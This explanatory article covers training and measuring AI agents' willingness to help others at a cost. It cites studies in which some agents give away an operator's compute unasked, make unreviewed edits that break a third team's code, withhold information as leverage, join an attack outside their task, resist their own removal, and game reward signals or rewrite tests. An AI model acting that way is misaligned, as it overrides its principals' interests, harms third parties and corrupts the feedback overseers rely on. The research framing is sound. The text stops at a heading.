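# Rewarding AI agents for helping at a cost, and how such rewards are gamed

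## What it means for an AI agent to help at a cost

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages, spending money or booking computing time. Most current agents run on a large language model, and more and more of them work alongside other agents and people who have their own tasks. Sometimes an agent can help one of them only by doing worse at its own task. Whoever trains the agent has to decide how much of this help is right, then give feedback that produces that much and no more. The feedback is usually a number, which an agent can learn to raise without helping anybody.

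Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a simple case. An agent has submitted jobs to a shared computing cluster, which has just enough capacity to finish them before a deadline. A second agent then arrives and cannot run anything unless the first agent pauses or cancels some of its jobs. The question is whether the first agent should do so.

### The rule

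A prosocial act is one that benefits someone other than the agent, such as giving up places in the queue. The cost, *c*, is what the agent gives up inside the task by helping, which here is the jobs that will now miss their deadline. The benefit, *b*, is how much better off the helped party is than if the agent had not acted. So if the cluster was going to free up a minute later anyway, the newcomer gains only one minute, however many jobs the agent cancelled.

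The trade-off weight, *w*, is how much a unit of another's benefit counts against a unit of the agent's own cost. The agent helps when

*w* × *b* > *c*.

Suppose the agent loses *c* = 3 points by helping and the other party gains *b* = 8. If the agent gives the other party's gain a weight of *w* = 0.5, the gain counts for 4 points, which is more than 3, so the agent helps. At *w* = 0.3 the gain counts for only 2.4 points, so the agent doesn't help. The break-even weight is *c*/*b*, or 3/8 = 0.375.

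Researchers disagree about what "prosocial" means, and the definition above relies on outcomes. Many psychologists instead require an intention to benefit someone. *Prosociality is centred on intentions, not outcomes* (2025) also asks who judges the benefit: a child may protest at being buckled into a seatbelt, yet it would be odd to deny that the parent's act is prosocial. According to *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, most authors in animal research leave motives out and consider only costs and benefits. On that approach, a prosocial act may cost the actor nothing, while an altruistic act must cost something. Defining prosociality by outcome suits AI training, because a training set-up can score outcomes but cannot directly observe intentions. However, someone still has to decide what counts as a benefit, as in the seatbelt case, and measure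 *b* and *c* on one scale. The rules of a game with points provide that scale, but no such rules set the scale for comparing a delayed job with a colleague's missed deadline.

### Where the weight comes from

Psychologists call *w* the welfare trade-off ratio, the weight a person puts on someone else's welfare relative to her own. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, write a person's utility as her own welfare plus λ times the other's, where λ is the ratio. Horner, Quillien and Moore (2025), in *Exploring the Intuitive Theory of Empathy*, give the utility of a helpful act as λ*B* − *C*. This is the rule above with λ in place of *w*, so the act is worth doing when λ*B* − *C* is positive. The formula comes partly from kin selection theory in biology, where the weight is the degree of relatedness between two animals.

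The best reason to treat the ratio as a single number is that people behave as if they had one. In *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others*, Delton, Jaeggi and colleagues (2023) asked 167 students in California to make 60 hypothetical choices about a close friend and the same 60 about an acquaintance. In some of these, the student chose between $75 for the other person and $34, $49 or $64 for herself. As the sum for herself rises, someone with a fixed ratio should switch from giving to keeping only once. A single switch point accounted for about 97% of the students' choices, compared with the 71% expected from random answers. Scrambling the order of the questions made almost no difference.

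The students' average ratio was 0.62 for friends and 0.34 for acquaintances. In the example with 3 and 8 points, where the threshold is 0.375, the average student would therefore help a friend but not an acquaintance. But individual ratios varied widely (the standard deviation was about 0.35 in both cases), and the pattern is not universal. Students in Buenos Aires averaged 0.75 for friends and 0.50 for acquaintances, so the average student there would help both. Among the Shuar, forager-horticulturalists in the Ecuadorian Amazon, the ratio was about 0.45 for friends, acquaintances and siblings alike.

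A person's *w* therefore varies with the relationship and the moment. Delton and colleagues propose that the mind computes it from cues such as kinship, the other's generosity, what is at stake and who is watching. This doesn't determine the right *w* for a machine. A developer who gives an agent a weight of 0.5 is choosing the value, not observing it as one would a Californian student's ratio, and may have to defend that choice.

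### Who pays

An agent that helps can give up task score, meaning points in a game or marks for finished work. Cassel and colleagues recall an example from the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which roughly 700 agents joined an attack outside their assigned task. An investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found agents sacrificing their own scores to test techniques for the benefit of the others. An act can thus be prosocial without being good, because the definition requires only that someone else gains. An agent can also give up time or budget, as with the places in the queue, or its own continued operation. If an agent in a simulated world hands over the last of its energy, it loses every point it would have earned afterwards. That loss counts as a large value of *c*, and it also ends whatever help the agent might have given later.

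In a training game, the agent bears these costs because no one else can. Outside the game, the agent usually works for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and the principal bears them instead. The jobs on the cluster, for example, belong to the operator. Cassel and colleagues state that an agent that gives up its places departs from what its operator asked, in order to serve an interest the operator never asked it to consider. In another of their set-ups, an agent moderates conversations, and stepping into a hostile exchange leaves up to 200 other threads unreviewed at the end of its shift. It is hard to see what the agent itself loses there, but the operator loses coverage, and so do the people or agents in the unread threads.

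This matters, first, because the weight in the rule should be that of whoever bears the cost. Suppose the 3 points are three hours of computing time that a customer has bought, and an agent with *w* = 0.5 gives them away. The customer, who gives strangers' jobs a weight of 0.1, values the stranger's gain at 0.8 and loses 3. Similarly, an employee can be generous with her own lunch, but her employer would object if she gave away the stock, even to someone hungrier. Generosity with a principal's resources is also poor evidence of what an agent would give up of its own. An agent can't learn the difference between its own resources and a principal's from a game in which the points belong to nobody else, so it may well keep giving points away in a job where they are a customer's money.

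### Reinforcement learning, reward models and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, some procedure gives its behaviour a numerical score called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's internal parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely in similar situations. Over many thousands of attempts, the agent's behaviour shifts toward whatever scores well. For some tasks a program can compute the reward, for instance by running tests on the agent's code or checking its answer to a sum. The training algorithm uses the reward, but the agent need never see it.

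No program can check whether a reply was considerate, so for such qualities developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an output. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the standard method in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Under the usual statistical assumption, the gap between the two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one response. Developers then train the language model to raise its score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. A cheaper variant replaces the human raters with another language model, and both methods reduce many human considerations to one number.

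That number is a proxy for what the developers want, and the two can diverge. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues explain that high scores go together with real quality early in training, but stronger optimisation then pushes the model toward unusual outputs that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, where superficial features dominate the score. Gaming the reward, or reward hacking, means raising the reward signal without bringing about what it was supposed to measure. Automatic checks can be gamed too, since a coding agent may be able to rewrite the tests. When an agent is rewarded for helping at a cost, the risk is that it scores as generous while it gives up nothing or while nobody gains.

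### A sacrifice of points, not of reward

Suppose nobody games anything, and developers write the rule straight into the reward:

*R* = own points + *w* × the other's points.

In the running example, the change in each quantity is as follows.

| | Own points | Other's points | *R* at *w* = 0.5 | *R* at *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | −3 | +8 | +1 | −0.6 |
| Agent does not help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

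At *w* = 0.5, helping loses the agent 3 points and raises *R* by 1. An agent that maximized only *R* would help every time, much as a salesman on commission buys his clients lunch. The salesman pays for the lunch but earns the money back in commission by the end of the month.

So the cost in the rule and the reward in training are different quantities, though people often use "sacrifice" for a loss of either. When training rewards a sacrifice, the agent gives up points but not reward. If helping also lowered *R*, training would make it rarer. Help that doesn't raise *R* may survive for a while, perhaps because the model picked up the habit from the human writing it first learned from. But if reinforcement learning itself produced the help, then helping has on average raised *R*. Watching the trained agent give up points therefore cannot, by itself, show that it cares about others.

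If an agent was rewarded for helping at a cost, its help shows neither that it cares about others nor that it doesn't. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that the way reinforcement learning works does not imply that such an agent really wants reward and helps only to get it. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded act. If an agent is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, training probably strengthens its routines for spotting and binning rubbish. It would strengthen a wish for reward only if thoughts about reward were already guiding the agent. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that care chiefly about genetic fitness. One could add that parents' care for their children also spread because it led to more surviving offspring, and few people would call it fake for that reason.

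Turner limits the argument to one family of algorithms (policy-gradient methods without a learned model of the world), and others dispute it. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a web forum, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Whichever view is right, an agent that values the other party's points, an agent that values reward, and an agent that gives way out of habit can all make the same choice in the table. Telling them apart requires looking inside the agent or at cases where the choice that benefits the other party is not the one that earns the most reward.

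Cassel and colleagues claim only to measure *apparent* regard for others, because an agent that shares resources may be doing so to reach some larger goal, or may simply be following human norms. Inferring motives from actions is not easy with human helpers either. Horner and colleagues had people read short stories in which a man could help a friend in trouble, and found only weak evidence that readers could infer from his actions whether he felt empathy, though they suspect that their study design partly explains this result.

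### Free help, and too much help

Even setting motives aside, most help is poor evidence of how large *w* is. When *c* is zero, the rule reduces to *w* × *b* > 0, so an agent with any positive weight will help. An agent with a weight of 0.001 and one with a weight of 0.9 will both point a lost user to the right page. A chatbot's everyday help is mostly of this kind, or is even weaker evidence, because answering the user is its task and earns it points.

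A choice with a real cost reveals more, but only a little. In Qi and colleagues' example, choosing between $5 for yourself and $10 for someone else shows only which side of 0.5 your ratio lies on. Refusing a stranger your coat on a cold night is consistent with any ratio from slight self-preference to active malice. In the running example, an agent that gives up 3 points to provide 8 has a weight above 0.375. If it then refuses to give up 5 to provide the same 8, its weight is below 0.625. Narrowing the range further takes more choices, at costs where the agent might either help or refuse.

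The refusal at 5 points may also be right, and feedback has to be able to score it that way. Over-sacrifice means giving up more than the benefit warrants, or giving something up when nobody benefits. If the other party would gain 4 points instead of 8, an agent at *w* = 0.5 that still gives up 3 has sacrificed too much, and *R* falls by 1. The formula for *R* catches both this mistake and the opposite one, as long as both sides' points are measured correctly. Cruder feedback doesn't catch both. A bonus for every act of help trains an agent to help whenever the cost is below the bonus, whatever the benefit, and a reward for task score alone trains an agent never to help at a cost.

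Research on human helpers suggests what the first of these errors might look like inside an agent. In *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 215 people whether they would help in everyday situations drawn from a set of 100, such as a shopper who can't reach a tin on the top shelf. A weighted sum of costs and benefits, plus a constant for each person's general readiness to help, predicted the answers. A bonus for the act of helping would plausibly raise that constant in an agent without changing the weight on benefits. The agent would then help more often, but be no better at telling when the benefits justify the costs. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a more general mistake, in which a reward function mixes what people want for its own sake with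 what they want only as a means. Rewarding an agent for losing points would be an example, since nobody wants the loss for its own sake.

Some designs try to protect both sides. *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training assistants, combines the user's welfare and the model's into one score that falls to zero if either does and rises faster when the worse-off side gains. An assistant trained on such a score therefore cannot do well by ignoring the user's welfare or by giving up all of its own. When neither is zero, the score still implies a rate at which one trades off against the other, as any such formula must, whether or not its designers specified a *w*.

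## Measuring how much an agent will give up for others

Suppose an agent helps whenever *w* × *b* exceeds *c*. A researcher can find *w* from the agent's choices alone. She fixes the benefit *b* at, say, 8 points and offers the agent the same chance to help at a cost *c* of 1 point, then 2, then 3, and so on, until the agent refuses. At the switch point, *c*\*, the two sides of the rule are equal, so *w* = *c*\*/*b*. An agent that switches at 4 points has a weight *w* of 4/8, or 0.5.

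Real agents are noisier than this. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same model can help on one run and refuse on the next. The researcher therefore repeats every price many times and takes *c*\* to be the cost at which the agent helps in half the runs. A logistic curve is a common way to describe such choices:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*wb* − *c*)))

Here *k* is how sharply the agent responds to the gap between the weighted benefit and the cost. When *c* = *wb*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, whatever *k* is. With a large *k*, the curve is almost a step. With *k* near zero, it is almost flat, and the 50% point means little because the agent hardly responds to the cost. Estimating both the slope and the 50% point takes many runs. If the true rate is 50%, twenty runs give an estimate with a standard error of 11 percentage points.

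The rule also makes predictions that a single sweep of *c* can't test. If *w* is an exchange rate, doubling the benefit should double *c*\*. An agent with any positive weight should help when *c* is zero, and no agent should give anything up when nobody benefits. An agent that fails these tests may still have a 50% point, but dividing that point by *b* won't give a weight that applies in other situations.

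Even a clean curve can mislead, because the agent responds to costs and benefits as it understands them. It may read a description as an order. A role such as manager or monitor comes with duties that may affect its choice. The agent may also suspect a test and do what it expects the testers to approve of. In many experiments, the cost is only described in the prompt, so nobody loses anything whichever option the agent picks.

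### What a monitor will pay

Cassel and colleagues ran close to a full sweep of how much the monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, had to give up to step in in their moderation set-up. The model read a conversation in which one agent insulted another while asking it for coding help, and could let the conversation continue or intervene. The prompt stated how many threads would go unreviewed if the model intervened. The researchers varied this number from 0 to 200 and collected 60 decisions at each value, except at 30, where they collected 120.

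| Threads left unreviewed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of stepping in | 100% | 100% | 92% | 68% | 48% | 35% | 28% | 18% |

The estimated switch point, interpolated between 10 and 30 threads, is about 28 threads. The model evidently registered how many threads it would give up by stepping in. Its stated reasons never mentioned the queue when stepping in meant giving up no threads. After the runs that required giving up 30 or more, the researchers asked what had constrained it, and all 480 responses cited that requirement.

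Converting the switch point of 28 threads into a weight is harder, because the formula needs *b* in the same units as *c*, and nobody knows how many unreviewed threads one intervention is worth. That depends on what the other threads contain, and the prompt didn't give the rate of abuse. If one in thirty contains similar abuse, leaving 28 unreviewed means missing about one case, so a model that switches at that point gives the victim it can see about the same weight as a victim in the unreviewed threads. If abuse is rarer than that, the same switch point implies a lower weight.

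A bigger problem is that the table leaves out half the threads. The sweep covered six, and in three of them the model stepped in 80 to 100% of the time at every price, including 200. Cassel and colleagues openly state that they excluded those three as unresponsive. Averaging over all six would put the rate at a price of 200 between 49% and 59%, so the switch point for the whole set is around 200 threads or higher, about seven times the figure for the three reported threads. The abuse in the excluded threads may have been bad enough to justify every price tested, or the model may have applied a flat rule against abuse and ignored the price. Only a sweep to much higher prices could distinguish these explanations.

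Identically configured runs also gave different results. In a related experiment at a fixed price of 30, they differed by up to 35 percentage points in single cells, roughly the difference in the table between a price of 10 and a price of 60. The students whom Delton and colleagues tested were far more consistent, since a single switch point per person fitted nearly all their choices. There was also no actual queue, because each episode consisted of one decision about one thread, and the threads that would go unreviewed existed only in the prompt.

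### The same terms, opposite answers

A weight is worth measuring only if it carries over from one situation to another. The sweep was part of a larger study in which Cassel and colleagues tested five models in seven settings. Averaged over those settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard for the other agent 38% of the time, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 did so 27 to 32% of the time. The averages combine nine measures, from consoling a subagent after an abusive code review to giving up computing jobs. Because consoling a subagent takes only a sentence, the averages can't be used to estimate a weight.

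The models' ranking also changes from one test to another. Grok 4.3 came second from last overall, but as a monitor it stepped in 97% of the time when doing so meant giving up 30 threads, compared with 24% for GPT-5.5. On the shared computing cluster, it gave up 34% of its own jobs, while the other models gave up 16 to 23%.

Two of the settings can be compared more closely because their terms are nearly the same. In CI/CD, two agents run automated software tests on shared machines. One holds all the capacity, which is exactly enough for its own six batches of tests. The other has twelve batches that each need less capacity, and the holder would have to give up one and a half of its own batches to clear them all. In Procurement, one agent holds the whole budget for two purchasing desks, and by giving up one of its own six items it can fill the other desk's list of eight. If every batch and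 every item counts equally, the break-even weight is 0.125 in both settings (1.5/12 in CI/CD and 1/8 in Procurement). If batches are instead measured by capacity and items by money, it is close to 1 in both.

| Share of sessions in which the agent gave | CI/CD | Procurement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 88% | 19% |
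| Kimi K3 | 98% | 4% |

Four of the five models usually gave to others in CI/CD and usually kept everything in Procurement, whereas an agent that put a stable weight on others' interests would have behaved much the same in both. The most likely cause is the instructions. Under the Procurement prompt, the agent had to complete its assigned purchasing task, and according to the brief, any funds it transferred to the other desk would be unavailable for its own items. Under the CI/CD prompt, it only had to do what the situation called for. In one Procurement session, GPT-5.5 refused turn after turn, each time explaining that a transfer would leave its required list incomplete.

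That is a fair reason, since an agent with a list to fill presumably has a principal who wants it filled. But if the models gave their principal's interests more weight once the prompt spelled them out, the experiment measured how the models interpret their instructions, and the result will change whenever someone edits the prompt.

Agents that gave usually gave exactly what the other side needed. Of the 403 that gave capacity, 325 gave exactly 12,000 units, which cleared the other's backlog, and 58 of the 59 that sent enough money to count sent exactly the price of the other desk's whole list. Cassel and colleagues think giving in CI/CD behaves more like a norm than a continuous quantity. The rule also prescribes giving this way, since an agent above break-even should give until further gifts benefit nobody and then stop. Either way, most sessions show only whether an agent will give up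 one particular amount.

An agent's role seems to affect whether it helps, even when it gives up almost nothing by helping. Claude, Gemini and GPT consoled a struggling agent in 43% of episodes when they were its manager and in 14% when they were its peer, though the two settings also differed in other ways. It is harder to assess whether the models suspected they were being tested. They mentioned this suspicion in under 1% of transcripts, but a model can respond to signs of a test without writing that it has noticed them.

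### When turns run short

An agent may behave differently when it is told what it will lose by helping than when it runs short of something it needs. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) creates such a shortage by limiting the helper's turns. Two agents work in one code repository, on separate tasks with separate scores. One needs a change to a file that the other owns. Such requests are supposed to go to a reviewer, but the reviewer is unavailable, so the owner can help only by making the change itself, unreviewed. The owner never needs anything from the other agent, so the two cannot trade favours.

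The owner (the model GPT-6-Luna) did the favour in 86% of tasks when it had 15 turns per task, in 43% when it had 8, and in none when it had 4. Even with 4 turns, it succeeded at 98% of its own tasks. To check whether 4 turns were enough to help, Choudhury and colleagues kept that limit and added an instruction to help the requester when possible. The model then did the favour in 87% of tasks, so 4 turns had been enough.

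This is better evidence of sensitivity to cost than a number in a prompt, though it comes from one model and 20 sequences of tasks per condition. It still doesn't yield a weight, because the turn limit isn't the cost *c*, which is whatever the owner's task loses when a turn goes to somebody else. If the model could do both jobs in four turns, that loss may have been close to zero even at the limit where it never helped. The model may have been following a rule of thumb that it should finish its own work when time is short. Adding a single instruction also changed the rate of helping about as much as removing eleven turns did.

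Instructions could also lower the rate of favours, which fell to zero at the full 15 turns when agents were told to edit only what their own task required. A higher rate isn't always better. Some tasks were traps, in which the obvious change would break something for a third team that wasn't there to object, and about 45% of the favours in those tasks did break something. When a favour affects other people, *b* includes those effects as well as the requester's gain.

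### Voting for one's own removal

The most an agent can give up is its own continued operation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studied this in a simulated fishery adapted from GovSim. Five agents each need seven units of fish per round. In the harshest version, the lake can sustainably yield 28 units, enough for four agents, so if one accepts removal, the lake can feed the rest. When the lake can yield 50 units, it already covers the 35 that all five need, and removing an agent saves nobody.

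In 5,760 separate ballots, Rehm had eight models vote on one law that would permanently remove a named agent. The ballots varied the state of the lake, whether the law named the voter or a peer, and a short note at the end of the prompt. With no note, agents accepted their own removal 4% of the time under abundance, 8% under moderate pressure and 34% under fatal scarcity. Under fatal scarcity, acceptance rose to 91% with a note about duty to the community and fell to 2.5% with a note telling agents to act in their own interest. Each percentage pools 80 ballots.

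Rehm concludes that the agents have almost no stable disposition to discover. The same data allow a slightly less bleak reading, because the benefit to others mattered a good deal. Under abundance, acceptance stayed within a range of 9 percentage points across these notes and the others that Rehm plotted. The notes changed how much agents would give up mainly when somebody stood to gain by it, as we would expect if the notes changed *w*. They were also closer to instructions than to neutral framing. Telling an agent that it has a duty to the community comes close to telling it what its weight should be, and these agents mostly complied.

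The agents also had to see that the cost would fall on them. In a second set of ballots, Rehm edited a law that an agent had written during a game. Only 8% of votes favoured the law when it removed a named agent at once, compared with 55% when the removal waited for a future crisis and the ballot named nobody. In the latter case, agents approved their own removal about as readily as a peer's. Naming the future victim cut approval by 39 points when the victim was the voter and by 5.5 points when it was another agent. A sweep that doesn't make clear to agents that they will bear the cost would therefore overstate *w*.

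The sacrifice in these ballots was hypothetical because no fishery continued after the vote. In the live games, where laws took effect, seven of the eight models were more likely to vote for their own bill when it removed a peer than when it removed the model itself. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bill 85% of the time when it removed a peer and 3% of the time when it removed Qwen.

### Paying when nobody gains

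Rehm's agents at least distinguished useful sacrifices from useless ones. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that agents did this much less in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 units per round into a common pool for ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, or 20 per player, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability *p*.

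The game has a break-even weight that changes with the risk. Take a player who expects the other five to pay their 20, and who cares only about average outcomes. If it pays 20 as well, it keeps 20. If it pays nothing, the group misses the target and it keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. So the cost of paying is

*c* = 40(1 − *p*) − 20 = 20 − 40*p*.

The others keep 20 each if the group succeeds and 20(1 − *p*) on average if it fails, so together they gain

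*b* = 5 × 20*p* = 100*p*.

At a risk of 0.1 this gives *c* = 16 and *b* = 10, so paying makes sense only for a player that values others' units at least 1.6 times as much as its own. This break-even weight falls to 0.27 at a risk of 0.3, and at 0.5 the player loses nothing on balance by paying. At zero risk no weight is high enough, because nobody gains from the payment. A player with a fixed weight of 0.5 should therefore pay nothing until the risk reaches a point between 0.2 and 0.3.

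Four of the five models did not do this when playing with copies of themselves. GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid about 20 units at every positive risk, and their average payments below and above the halfway mark differed by at most 0.2 units. At zero risk, GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing, but Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 20.9, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20.0 and Qwen3-235B 18.0. The fifth model, Grok 4.20, paid 37.4 of its 40 units. Those payments are clear cases of over-sacrifice.

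A strongly risk-averse player might pay its share even at low risk, as Huynh and colleagues acknowledge, but risk aversion can't explain paying at zero risk. Most models still paid after the researchers removed words such as "must" and "disaster", so loaded wording explains little of the paying either. When the researchers told each player that only its own final cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk and Qwen3-235B paid 4.8 units, while Grok 4.20 paid much as before. But with the same instruction, Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 units at a risk of 0.1. Between risks of 0.1 and 0.9, only GPT-5.6 Luna's payments changed substantially, rising from 7.7 units to 20.1.

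In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked the models which of two strategies earned more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at each level of risk they faced, but their play hardly changed from one level to another. The simplest explanation is that they habitually split the cost equally. A tester who had tried only a risk of 0.9 would have mistaken this habit for well-judged cooperation.

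### Withholding help that is free

Under the rule, an agent that gives any positive weight to others should help when helping costs nothing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight models released in 2025 in such a case. Ten copies of a model each hold some pieces of information and need pieces held by other copies to complete their tasks. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps the information. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfect play would have, the weaker o3-mini 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight, 79%.

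To test whether low output reflected incompetence, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the ceiling, so it was able to ask for information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, output was 15%. Its private notes were consistent with withholding, since in 39% of them it explicitly discussed holding information back or using it as leverage.

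The same diagnosis is less certain for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in ordinary play, but its output fell to 17% when software made the requests. The drop could be due to unwillingness or to trouble handling so many requests at once.

If o3 treated each piece of information as something to trade, then it didn't see *c* as zero, because sharing a piece meant giving up the chance to trade it. Yet sharing everything would have served the group better. A switch point measured in such a game would combine the agent's weight with its mistake about the cost. Paying the sender a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece nearly tripled o3's output, though only to about half of the ceiling. An agent may therefore need an incentive to help even when the designer sees no reason for it to refuse.

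Newer models also pass up chances to help when doing so has no visible downside. In Cassel and colleagues' setting with the abusive code reviewer, managers consoled the subagent in 33% of episodes but filed a complaint about the reviewer in only 4.4%, even though the code was still accepted in every episode with a complaint. The reviewer was a bot, however, so the managers may have seen little benefit in complaining about it.

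### Dividing money, and the features behind it

In the dictator game, a standard test of giving in economics, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on this game. With 100 units to divide, the model gave away 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people in earlier research. Changing one word of the prompt to give the model a selfish persona lowered the average to 22.1%, while a generous persona raised it to 49.1%.

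Each unit given costs the giver one unit and brings the recipient one unit, so the break-even weight is always 1. Under the simple rule, a player gives nothing if their weight is below 1 and everything if it is above 1, so a gift of 46% doesn't mean a weight of 0.46. Splitting the money requires another factor, such as gains that count for less as the recipient gets richer, or a norm of equal shares.

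Zhang and colleagues then looked for what inside the model produces the giving. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas. They selected the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts and tested whether these caused the difference in giving. When they ran the generous prompt but set the features most active in multi-step reasoning tasks to their values under the selfish prompt, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with an equal number of features chosen at random from the remainder lowered it by 0.6 points.

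The researchers also combined the differences into a single direction and pushed the model's activity along it, with no persona in the prompt. This also changed its behavior in other games. In the trust game, where an investor chooses how much to entrust to another player, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money, but it invested 43.2% when pushed toward generosity and 2.8% when pushed the other way. Its answers to three numerical puzzles hardly changed, so the push didn't just raise every number.

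This direction appears to have more to do with fair division than with *w*, a general weight on others' welfare, at least in this one small model. The evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything, so the responder gives up its own share to punish the proposer. A responder that cared more about the proposer's welfare should accept lower offers, but the push toward generosity raised the lowest offer that the model would accept.

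### What a trainer can infer

A trainer can reasonably assume that how much current models must give up to help affects what they do, since Claude Opus 4.8 stepped in less when it had to give up more, and GPT-6-Luna stopped doing favours as its turns ran out. But at the same break-even weight, GPT-5.5 gave 95% of the time under one set of instructions and 3% under another, so she can't assume that a model starts with a single weight that training only has to raise or lower. Any weight she measures applies to the model with that prompt and in that role.

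Such a measurement can still be useful for comparing an agent before and after training. If the sweep and its wording stay the same, much of the error that makes the absolute figure unreliable affects both runs alike. The change has to be larger than the variation between identical runs, and a difference of 20 points in a single cell could easily be noise. Repeating the sweep with several rewordings of the prompt would also show whether training changed the agent's choices in general or only its response to one familiar sentence.

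She should also measure the switch point at two levels of benefit. Wu and colleagues' model of human helpers included a constant for each person's general readiness to help, and an agent may have one too. If so, the switch point is *c*\* = *wb* + *a*, where *a* is that constant in units of cost, and dividing *c*\* by *b* doesn't give *w* unless *a* is zero. Suppose an agent switches at 5 points when the benefit is 8, and at 9 points when the benefit is 16. Dividing each switch point by its benefit gives weights of 0.63 and 0.56. Taking the difference removes the constant and gives *w* = (9 − 5)/(16 − 8) = 0.5, which leaves *a* = 1. If training raises both switch points by the same amount, the agent has become more willing to help at any level of benefit, but *w* is still 0.5.

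## Choosing the exchange rate between cost and benefit and writing it into feedback

To train an agent to help when the benefit justifies the cost, a developer needs a target value of *w*. She can pick one herself or derive it from the paired comparisons that train reward models. To derive it, she shows raters the same situation with two endings, one where the agent helps and one where it refuses, and varies the cost of helping from pair to pair.

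### Working out *w* from comparisons

Suppose that helping always brings somebody a benefit of *b* = 10 points, and that raters answer as follows.

| Cost of helping, *c* | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer "help" | 88% | 50% | 2% |

Assume that their preferences follow the curve

P(help preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*wb* − *c*)))

This is the same curve that described an agent's own choices, except that β replaces *k* and measures how sharply the raters respond. Reward models usually use this curve too, so the score for helping should exceed the score for refusing by β(*wb* − *c*).

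At a cost of 4 the raters split evenly, which happens only when *wb* = *c*, so 10*w* = 4 and *w* = 0.4. At a cost of 2, *wb* − *c* is 2, and the natural logarithm of the odds (88 to 12) is also about 2, so β = 1. As a check, the curve with these values predicts that 1.8% of raters will prefer help at a cost of 8, which rounds to the 2% in the table.

One hundred independent comparisons at each cost level are enough to estimate *w* precisely, with a standard error of about 0.02. It is harder to tell whether individual raters share that weight. An even split at a cost of 4 could mean that every rater is torn, or that half would accept a higher cost and half would reject even that one. If each rater were perfectly consistent, the curve in the example would imply individual weights with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Delton and colleagues found about twice as much variation among Californian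 students, even when all of them were thinking of a friend. Real raters would probably produce a flatter curve, and many of them would disagree with the weight at its midpoint.

The method also assumes that the stated cost is true and that a gracious tone doesn't sway the raters.

### Comparisons that never vary the cost

Now suppose that every pair has a cost of 2. Raters still prefer help 88% of the time, but this gives only one equation, β(10*w* − 2) = 2, for two unknowns. The intended solution is *w* = 0.4 and β = 1, but *w* = 1 and β = 0.25 also satisfy the equation. A reward model that ignores cost and adds 2 to the score of any helpful act fits equally well.

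An agent that maximised the score from this last model would always help, even at a cost of 8, where 98% of the raters would have wanted it to refuse. The developer could easily miss the problem, because the reward model would also predict new comparisons perfectly as long as the cost was 2. Ordinary chatbot data is probably close to this case, since a fuller answer usually takes nothing from anyone except some computing time.

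The benefit has to vary too, as it does when a researcher measures an agent's switch point. If the benefit is always the same, a weight on the benefit looks the same as a willingness to help that doesn't depend on the benefit. Some pairs should have a benefit of zero, so that the reward model's training data includes raters rejecting a sacrifice that helps nobody.

Developers can also ask raters for separate judgements instead of an overall verdict. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. Raters could similarly judge how much an act helped and, separately, how much it set back the agent's task. These judgements would probably be more consistent, but they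 would not include an exchange rate, so the developer would have to supply one.

### A price or a minimum

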